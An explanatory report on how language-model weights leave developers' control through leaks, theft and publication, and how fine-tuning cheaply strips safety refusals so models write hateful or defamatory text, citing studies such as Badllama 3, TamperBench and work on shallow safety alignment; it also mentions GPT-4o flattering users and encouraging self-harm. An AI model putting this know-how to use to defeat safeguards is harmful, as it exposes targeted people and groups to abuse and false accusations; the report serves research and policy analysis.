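# Retraining leaked and open language models to produce defamatory and hateful text

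## Open weights, safety training and the two kinds of harmful text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. They can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and train it to write hateful text or false accusations against real people.

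Four questions about such a case need separate answers: whether the developer published the weights or somebody leaked them, whether the model had any safety training to remove, whether anyone retrained it, and whether the text it produced was hateful or defamatory. A model trained only to continue text has no refusals to remove, and may produce abuse without any retraining. A police researcher may remove the refusals from a published model to simulate a terrorist plot, without generating any hateful text.

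### What a developer keeps, and what it gives up

NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and internet policy, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A public-radio report, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, compares them to knobs and dials on a machine, although nobody sets weights by hand or could label them all. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the file for their 70-billion-parameter model is 132 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive.

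Most people never touch the weights of the models they use. They type into a web page, or their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another). The text travels to the developer's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. While that arrangement lasts, the developer can:

- log what users ask and what the model answers, and look for patterns of abuse;
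- filter requests on the way in and answers on the way out;
- update the model or its filters for everyone at once;
- suspend a user's access;
- withdraw the model altogether.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, gives much the same list and says the developer loses all of these powers once a model is publicly downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

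An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and change the model. A developer can publish a corrected version, but users must choose to install it, and those who want the uncorrected behaviour will not.

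A model run as a service can still be misused. Users get around hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded requests, and NTIA notes that some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. But the developer still holds the weights and can respond to misuse it finds.

### One model, stage by stage

A group of Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus. The model is convenient to study stage by stage because the team published the weights from the end of each main stage of training. The smaller version of Apertus 1.5, with eight billion parameters, went through all the stages below.

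The model began as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The developers trained the first generation on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and version 1.5 on about four trillion more. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with three more questions like it. It has not been trained to decline requests. The developers had already made some safety choices at this stage by removing toxic text and personal information from the training data.

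Instruction training came next, using about 3.7 million example conversations that each paired a request with a good reply. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first generation, describes this stage as teaching the model to recognise kinds of task, keep track of a conversation and match the user's level of formality. Only about 16,000 of the examples in version 1.5 were refusal-style safety examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics, code and following exact instructions.

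Most of the model's refusals came from the last two stages of training, which were its safety training. In the first, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second model judged them, and training adjusted the weights to make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. In the second, a judge compared each answer with a published charter of principles and wrote feedback, and training adjusted the weights to make the model answer more as it would have if it had seen that feedback.

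| Stage of Apertus 1.5 8B | What it adds | Refusals on borderline prompts | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continues text | not reported | In the weights |
| Instruction training | Answers requests | 3.6% | In the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Gets checkable tasks right | 7.6% | In the weights |
| Preference training | Favours answers a judge prefers | 79.0% | In the weights |
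| Charter training | Follows stated principles | 81.5% | In the weights |
| Output filter | Blocks or flags finished text | does not apply | Separate program |

These refusal rates come from a test made of prompts that resemble harmful requests, many of them innocent, so a high rate partly reflects needless caution. The rates still help show where refusals enter the model. They rose more than tenfold in the preference stage, which is somewhat surprising because the judge there scored answers only for helpfulness. Xu and colleagues also tested plainly harmful requests. The finished model complied with 1.3% of these when they were made directly, and with 31.5% when they used manipulative wording that people had devised to defeat refusals.

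An output filter is a separate program that reads what the model has written and decides whether to pass it on, without changing the model's weights. Xu and colleagues used such classifiers to score toxicity in their tests. To limit misuse of the released files, however, they rely on the model's safety training, an acceptable-use policy, a channel for data-protection requests and outside evaluation before release. A filter would add little protection against someone determined to misuse the files. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing with open weights, but note that anyone who runs the model can easily switch them off.

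### Why changing a model costs so much less than making one

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it for instruction training and safety training. Someone who downloads the resulting model and trains it to stop refusing uses the same method to change the same weights, with a different aim.

Fine-tuning takes less computation than base training because it starts with a model that has already learned grammar, facts and style from trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the large early stage of training, so later stages mainly change how they use it.

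A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For a given model N is fixed, so cost follows the quantity of text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle: 5.93 trillion tokens in the main training of the seven-billion-weight version, another 150 billion in further rounds of base training, and 45 billion in the family's post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. For a model of that size, the main training alone works out at roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, against 1.9 × 10²¹ for the post-training, a ratio of about 130 to one. The formula leaves out the text a model has to generate for itself during reinforcement learning, so the true gap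 is somewhat narrower.

Fine-tuning also costs far less than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the larger, 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Base training took about 47 of those days, and everything afterwards took about nine. Fine-tuning itself requires less than nine days, because that figure includes parallel trials, evaluations and cluster faults. One instruction-training run used 256 processors for 36 hours, or about $18,000 at the same price.

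The difference in computing is larger for Apertus. Its preference stage, which raised refusals from 7.6% to 79.0%, ran for under 12 hours on 24 four-processor machines, or at most about 1,150 processor-hours. The charter stage took 256. The continued base training of the same model took about 225,000, on top of the original training of the first generation. The developers therefore added most of the model's refusals with about half a percent of the processor-hours they had just used on the base. Someone else may need more computing to remove them, but there is no reason to expect removal to take nearly as much as training a new model.

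Xu and colleagues assume that later training can remove refusals. Before releasing Apertus, they made copies of their candidate models with the refusals removed and tested what those copies could do, because they consider the model's limited ability the main defence against malicious use. That position is sensible for nerve agents, where a small model may lack the necessary knowledge, but it is much less reassuring for hateful or defamatory text, since any model that writes fluent sentences already has the necessary ability.

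### Hateful text and defamatory text

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people for a protected trait such as race, religion or sex. Its legal definition varies by country. Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that is communicated to others and harms that person's reputation. Courts add other conditions, such as the publisher's degree of fault.

In an invented example, someone writes, "Osric Pennefold, treasurer of the Little Wendham gardening club, kept forty pounds of the raffle money." The sentence defames him if it is false, but his neighbours may generally say it if it is true. A program cannot determine whether it is true from the wording alone and would need the club's accounts. The sentence is also polite, so a detector of abusive language would have no grounds to block it.

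Hateful text is usually easier to recognise than defamatory text. A reader can tell that a sentence calling the followers of a religion less than human is hateful without checking any facts. Some cases are harder, since a historian may quote such a sentence to condemn it, and a writer may use a coded phrase that only insiders recognise. But most of the evidence is in the text and its immediate context, so a classifier can learn to detect much hateful text.

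Xu and colleagues made the same split when they tested Apertus. For hate, they used standard automated benchmarks, in some of which the model continues a text and a classifier scores the result. The eight-billion-weight model produced toxic text 0.5% of the time on an English continuation benchmark and 7.9% on a multilingual one. For defamation, they combined a benchmark of factual errors with manual questioning. Testers asked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian about private individuals and about a lawsuit that had never happened. The model mostly declined to describe the individuals, and it almost always rejected the made-up lawsuit, except in Serbian.

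On short factual questions in general, the same model gave a false answer 71.5% of the time and a correct one 15.2%, and declined the rest. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on toxicity and still answer most such questions falsely. These tests measure accidental falsehoods, which a user receives after asking in good faith. Someone who sets out to defame Mr Pennefold already has a false claim and needs the model only to write it up, so better factual accuracy in the model would not protect Mr Pennefold much.

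The two categories can overlap, as when someone falsely accuses a named person of a crime and presents the crime as typical of that person's religion. A hate classifier might flag the generalization about religion without assessing whether the accusation is false.

### From the developer to the person who publishes

Defamation also requires that the statement reach other people. Accusations kept in a file on a private laptop do not yet meet that requirement, so it matters who did what. Suppose the sentence about Mr Pennefold came from a modified model, meaning a copy whose weights someone other than the developer has changed. The developer trained the original, and either the developer published the weights or a leaker did so without permission. A modifier then retrained the model to drop its refusals. A host stored the modified copy for download, or ran it for customers. Finally, someone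 asked the model for the sentence and published it by posting it where the village would read it.

Not every case has all five. An open-weight release has no leaker, and a base model used unchanged has no modifier. One person can modify a model, run it at home and publish its output. A host that only stores files can see downloads, while one that runs the model can log and filter its customers' use and suspend their accounts, much as the original developer could.

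Tse and colleagues stress that a single altered copy, once shared, can supply many users whom the developer can neither see nor trace. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across national borders, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. Someone may publish a false sentence about Mr Pennefold without ever having heard of the person who modified the model, who may not know that Mr Pennefold exists.

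## How model weights escape a developer's control and why they cannot be recalled

Model weights leave a developer's control when a recipient passes them on, an intruder copies them, or the developer publishes them. The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, Facebook's owner. Its weights leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

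### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft kept their newest models on their own servers at the time, but Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. The researchers had to apply individually and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Complete copies therefore sat on computers that Meta did not run, kept there mainly by the researchers' agreement to the licence.

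On Friday 3 March someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the whole set of LLaMA models. The link spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. One user filed a request on Meta's public code page to have the link added there. Others put copies of the models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. People also got LLaMA running on modest equipment. One person ran the largest version on a single data-centre processor, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a laptop.

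Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* says Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and that it still thought its approach balanced "responsibility and openness". Meta did not explain how the file had reached 4chan. On Monday 6 March, it said it would keep giving models to approved researchers, according to Nellis's Reuters report, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

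That same Monday, Meta asked Hugging Face to take copies down. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero posted the request on one uploader's page and invited the uploader and Meta to explain themselves in public. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. Two weeks later, Meta sent a formal copyright notice to GitHub.

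The leaked LLaMA was a base model with no built-in refusals, so people who got it to write abuse in March 2023 had not broken any safeguard inside it. Some accounts of the leak get this wrong, including *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023), an article on extremists' use of chatbots, which repeats 4chan users' claim that they had found ways around LLaMA's built-in safety features. Those users may well have changed how the model behaved by prompting it or training it further.

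The same confusion appears in a letter that U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, sent to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. They observed that ChatGPT declined to write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it and also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. Because ChatGPT had been through safety training and LLaMA had not, the comparison supports a complaint that Meta distributed a model without refusals, but it is not evidence of how well refusals survive a leak.

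Their main charge was about foresight. Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely, they argued, and it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They gave the company nine days to answer nine questions, among them:

- how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them;
- what technical and administrative safeguards it had put in place against onward copying;
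- what it had done since the leak to track copies and their uses;
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API, or inside a restricted environment that Meta ran.

The last of these is the most pointed, because either arrangement would have kept the file on Meta's machines, though it would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage. The senators granted that full access to a model allows testing and joint development that closed systems do not. They were sceptical of the word "leak", which they put in quotation marks, and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that experts saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, and Meta restated its commitment to open science.

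### Customers, intruders and publication

Outsiders other than researchers also hold copies of model weights. On or about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The model accepted prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI company, and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. People guessed that Mistral had leaked it deliberately. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

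Mistral had quantised the customer's copy, rounding the weights to shorter numbers so that the model would run on weaker machines. It had also watermarked the copy, which can help a developer work out whose copy leaked but does not stop anyone from running it. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal, and instead left a joking comment under the upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". He may have been relaxed about the leak because he considered the model old and Mistral regularly published weights anyway.

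On 6 October 2022, an intruder stole files from NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures, three days after the service launched its image generator. At the end of November its owner, Anlatan (2022), complained to GitHub about a user who was distributing its "model and development code". The company had caught the same user once before. The user's page linked to downloads of the stolen software and included some of the company's server code, and Anlatan listed 23 further copies of the page under other people's accounts. The stolen image generator was Anlatan's customised version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

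The NovelAI case appears to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The report may not count the case because it covers general-purpose AI and NovelAI's product was a specialised image generator, or because a company's own complaint was not treated as confirmation. The report also warns that some developers have made no public commitment on securing weights, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

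Several security incidents in 2026 sound like weight thefts, but none of the following is a confirmed one:

- In April a group of users got into Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, reportedly by guessing where it was located online. The headline on the story by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, calls this a leak. But the users had reached a model running as a service, with no report that they copied its weights, and a developer can shut off that kind of access.
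- In May hackers offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for sale at around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. They had about five gigabytes of source code, including code for training and fine-tuning. At the precision of the 132-gigabyte Apertus file, five gigabytes would hold a model of only about 2.6 billion weights, so the haul could not have included one of Mistral's large models at that precision. Mistral said that its core systems were unaffected.
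- In July an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's own account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), lists some internal datasets and several credentials among the things it reached, and no weights.

The public record probably undercounts theft. The people behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks posted their files where thousands would see them. A government or rival company that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might never find out.

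Deliberate publication is now the most important way that weights leave a developer's control, because people who want a model to retrain can get one without a leak. On 18 July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, and it went on publishing new versions until Llama 4 in April 2025. Other developers publish weights too.

### Why copies cannot be called back

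A copy of a weights file contains the same numbers in the same order as the original, so the thousandth copy of LLaMA works as well as the first. It also runs without any contact with Meta.

BitTorrent made the leak harder for Meta to contain. The link on 4chan used this system, which splits a file into pieces that downloaders send to one another, so there is no central store for a court or a company to close. The software also checks each piece against a short code calculated from the original contents and discards any piece that doesn't match, so a developer cannot sabotage the exchange by feeding in damaged pieces. Deleting the 4chan post would have hidden the link from later visitors, but the file would have stayed on every machine that already had it.

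Even a very successful clean-up would probably fail. Suppose 403 people each keep a private copy (403 happens to be the number of GitHub pages that Meta's notice removed), and that a legal threat persuades each of them, independently, to delete it with probability 0.99. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.99⁴⁰³ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2%. On average four copies survive, and one is enough to supply everybody again. Real people aren't independent in this way, and a scare might frighten all of them at once. But the number of people who downloaded LLaMA is unknown, and Meta could not have written to most of them.

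A model fine-tuned from LLaMA keeps most of the capabilities that Meta trained into the original, and it would still work if every copy of the original were deleted. Derived models are also harder to find. A host can block a known file by its fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and so does rounding all the weights (quantising). Mistral had retrained its leaked model from Llama 2 and then quantised it, and after the leak another user posted a version in the longer number format. A search for the exact file that the customer received would miss that last version.

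### What licences and legal notices achieved

Meta's notice to GitHub, dated 20 March 2023, relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that protects hosts from copyright claims if they promptly remove material after a complaint. The notice identified a single page, but Meta's agent added that, based on a sample, most or all copies of that page also seemed to infringe (Meta, 2023). GitHub's policy allowed it to act on that statement for networks of more than 100 copies, and it disabled all 403 pages the next day.

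The notice succeeded in a narrow sense, but the page Meta had named held only a short program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. The notice did not affect the weight files themselves or the torrent. NovelAI's owner had a similar experience, with the same user returning after a first notice. Such complaints make a file harder for a casual visitor to find and keep it off the sites where companies and universities look for software, but a determined person can still get it through a different link.

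It is also unclear whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights at all. American copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not facts or methods of operation. The argument against protection is that a training program calculated the billions of numbers, with no person choosing any of them, and that they serve only to make a machine work. However, people chose the training text and designed the model, and the law protects ordinary computer code, which is also functional. The argument against protection seems stronger for the numbers themselves. The public availability of LLaMA's training text is a weak reason to think the weights must be free for all, because much of the text that anyone can read online is still under copyright, and the legal status of the training text does not settle that of the weights.

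GitHub did not have to resolve any of this, because a host that receives a notice in proper form will usually remove the material first. The person who posted it can object, and the host may then restore it unless the complainant goes to court within about two weeks. The 403 removals followed from this procedure, so they are weak evidence of who owns weights. Anlatan had a stronger claim than Meta because its complaint covered copied source code as well as a model.

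If copyright does not protect weights, a licence is just a contract, and it binds only the people who agree to it. Meta could have pursued an approved researcher who passed LLaMA on, but it had no contract with a stranger who downloaded the model from 4chan. The same gap exists for models that Meta publishes deliberately. Its licence for Llama 3.2 explicitly covers trained weights, but someone who gets the file from a friend may never have accepted the terms, and Meta would have to rely on copyright to pursue that person.

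Unlike copyright, trade-secret law does not require a human author, but it protects information only while it is secret, and a torrent destroys secrecy within days. The information must also be valuable because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it so. When a model is stolen, the law can support a claim for damages against the thief or the disloyal employee, and perhaps against someone who knowingly took the file from them early on. Neither Meta nor Anlatan raised a trade-secret claim in its notice to GitHub, and doing so would not have helped, because the notice procedure deals only with copyright.

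Legal pressure works best on identifiable people who have something to lose. In May 2026, according to AI-Radar, Meta sent a legal notice to a free-software project that was distributing altered versions of Llama models, and the project removed them from every repository it controlled. It could not remove copies that other people had already downloaded, just as Meta had been unable to recall downloaded copies of LLaMA.

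### What the leak itself changed

Guzman (2023) reported within the week, in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, that the leak had revived an argument about whether AI research should be open or closed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model gave someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He told CyberScoop that the general public still could not easily use LLaMA, but every malicious actor who looked for it could.

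Within about two weeks, Siegel found 4chan users sharing hateful chatbots, some built on LLaMA and others on publicly available tools. His evidence is mostly users' own screenshots, which show what people managed to do but not how many did it or how many others read the results. It is also hard to attribute all of this misuse to the leak. One LLaMA chatbot that users prompted into hate speech was built by a software engineer who, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so that chatbot might have existed without the leak.

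The favourable reading has much the same problem, because its usual example, Alpaca, did not depend on the 4chan leak and so is a poor argument for the benefits of one. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA, at modest cost, to follow instructions. It showed how much a small team could do with Meta's weights, which is a good argument for giving them to researchers. But the Stanford team were exactly the sort of people Meta was approving for access. They held back their own trained weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, and they took their public demonstration offline soon after launch, after it gave false and troubling answers.

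The torrent extended access to hobbyists, small companies, and the 4chan users themselves, people who would not have applied or whom Meta would have turned down. *Runaway LLaMA* cites earlier open models to conclude that openness does more good than harm overall, but it offers no measurements. It also concedes that the leak favoured bad actors, since conscientious researchers would respect Meta's terms.

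The leak gave these people only a short head start. Llama 2 came out four and a half months after the torrent, and anyone who accepted its licence could get it. Meta published a base model, like the one that had leaked, and a chat model with safety training. People who wanted the chat model's skill at following instructions without its refusals could now try to retrain it to stop refusing.

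## How further training removes a model's refusals

The chat version of Llama 2 usually refused harmful requests with stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave its smallest version 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Much of the effect of safety training on these models was to make such openings likely, and fine-tuning can make them unlikely again.

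### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi and colleagues first tested the base models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Refusals are common enough in ordinary text that a base model can usually complete one.

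Safety training could therefore get most of its effect from a shortcut, by raising the probability of a refusal's opening and leaving everything after it alone. To find out whether it had, the researchers took harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answer, they measured how differently the safety-trained model and its base model would predict the next one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026), a later paper on training safer reasoning models, writes the average at position k as

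KL(k) = (1/|D_k|) × Σ D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ).

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and y_<k is the part of the answer before position k. The sum runs over D_k, the examples that have a token at that position. Each π stands for one model's probabilities for every possible next token, and "aligned" means safety-trained. For any two sets of probabilities P and Q,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × ln( P(v) / Q(v) ),

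summed over every possible token v. This is zero when P and Q match and grows as they differ. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the first position, one opening a refusal and the other opening an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.05, the divergence is about 2.84. If the two models later give the likelier of two tokens 0.60 and 0.55, it is only about 0.005.

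For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the curve is high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Consistent with this, the Llama 2 chat model completed harmful answers 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% when given the first forty. It still stopped short of completing many harmful answers, so the safety training probably had some effect later in the reply.

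A toy example shows why such a change is easy to reverse. Suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98. Its log-odds of refusing are

ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9.

If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 6, they become −2.1, and the probability of a refusal becomes

1 / (1 + e^2.1) ≈ 0.11.

The retrained model starts an answer about nine times in ten and writes the rest from what it learned in base training, which retraining does not change. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about safety training, which lowers the chance that a harmful ability will show but does not remove the ability.

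Real models can change about as abruptly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. This model's predictions were most wrong at the start of a compliant answer, so fine-tuning had the most effect on the same few positions that safety training had changed.

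Two things could explain why safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so the training data does not include that case. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

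Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument that training has little to correct in the later tokens of a refusal if the base model can already finish it with confidence. They prove that where the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient (the push that training exerts on the weights) is at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant. At ε = 0.02 that is 0.2C. But their measurements on two Llama models support only a weaker version of the assumption, and they count a probability of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is too loose to show that the gradient is small. The argument is plausible but unproven for real refusals.

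Llama 2 and the first Gemma are now old models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper for this. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are somewhat different. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal that predicts refusal in several such models with partial safety training. The signal stayed strong through most of the working and dropped sharply just before the answer. The outcome again depended on a few positions, this time near the end of the working.

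Developers can also make safety training reach deeper into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary preference training suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3 on the paper's scale, and a staged version suppressed it by 9.0. Qi and colleagues used a different method to deepen Llama 2's safety training and found that the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

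### Deliberate removal

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, October 2023) reported removing Llama 2's refusals with one processor and a budget of under $200, about three months after the model's release. After this further training, the largest chat model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

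The price soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing a model's refusals took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Removing Llama 3's refusals cost less than 50 cents for the version with eight billion weights and less than $2.50 for the version with 70 billion. Training Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, cost about a million times as much as removing the refusals of the larger Llama 3.

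In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that developers usually test the model they release, although a determined attacker will use a modified one. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, they gave a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to near 0%, and the model largely kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

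The study assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget also had to cover further training to make the model better at biology and hacking, so it is not an estimate of the cost of removing refusals.

On one biology test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model exceeded the human expert baseline. The released model had never refused the hacking exercises, and the extra training made little difference there. Overall, the modified model remained behind o3, a model that OpenAI ran on its own servers, and this helped persuade the company to publish gpt-oss.

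The study did not test hateful or defamatory text. Producing such text takes little more than fluent writing, so the study's first stage, which removed the refusals, is the most relevant part.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open models with up to eight billion weights, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and modification, and kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how far a reply complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification. In a smaller set of trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so size seems to offer no protection.

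Some of those 21 were base models with no safety training to remove. After modification, the base and chat versions were about equally harmful, with the base models slightly more harmful in the Qwen family and slightly less harmful in the Llama family.

As the 40 trials show, a clean result may take several attempts, but the extra attempts add little to the cost. At the *Badllama 3* price, 40 attempts on an eight-billion-weight model would come to about $20, plus the cost of testing each one.

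### Accidental loss

Most people fine-tune a model for tasks such as summarising documents or answering customers in a particular style. They aren't trying to change its refusals, but may weaken them without noticing.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, a Llama with one billion weights and a Mistral with seven billion, on each of two equal-sized general collections of questions and answers. Neither collection contained safety-related questions. The researchers repeated every run five times with a different random seed, a number that controls the randomness in training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 versions. They made another 50 by training Llama on answers it had written itself.

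The researchers then gave the models 440 unsafe requests covering 44 kinds of risk, and an automatic judge decided whether each reply complied. Compliance rose substantially whenever the models were trained on the answers that came with the collections, but far less when Llama was trained on its own answers. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from the new text and its style rather than from the process of retraining.

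The damage varied a lot between otherwise equivalent runs with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a gap of about 40 requests. Someone comparing two protective methods with one run of each could easily mistake a gap like that for a difference between the methods.

The researchers also scored the replies to hate-speech requests with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a passage toxic. Mistral's replies became more toxic on average and more variable after fine-tuning. Their mean score was only around 0.3, but some scored far higher. Llama complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. When asked for insults, a fine-tuned Llama wrote something irrelevant that scored 0.040, while the fine-tuned Mistral's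 reply scored 0.899.

The toxicity scores are also flawed, because a rebuke can score nearly as high as abuse. When the researchers gave one fine-tuned Llama the same request twice, it rebuked the user the first time (scoring 0.548) and wrote racist abuse the second (scoring 0.654).

It is also unclear which versions of the two models Fraser and colleagues started from. They describe both as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give are those of the base versions. If they used the base versions, part of the rise in compliance may come from the models learning to answer questions at all, and not from lost refusals. Before any modification, Hossain and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.31 for the Mistral base model and 0.64 for its chat version, apparently because the base model was bad at following instructions.

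In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with eight chat models that refused harmful requests. They used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. With general instructions or coding examples, 54 of 63 lightly fine-tuned versions of the seven main models reached that threshold. School mathematics and medical exam questions had the same effect in only one of the seven models. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to 26 points.

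To see what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, on each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, against 87% in the others.

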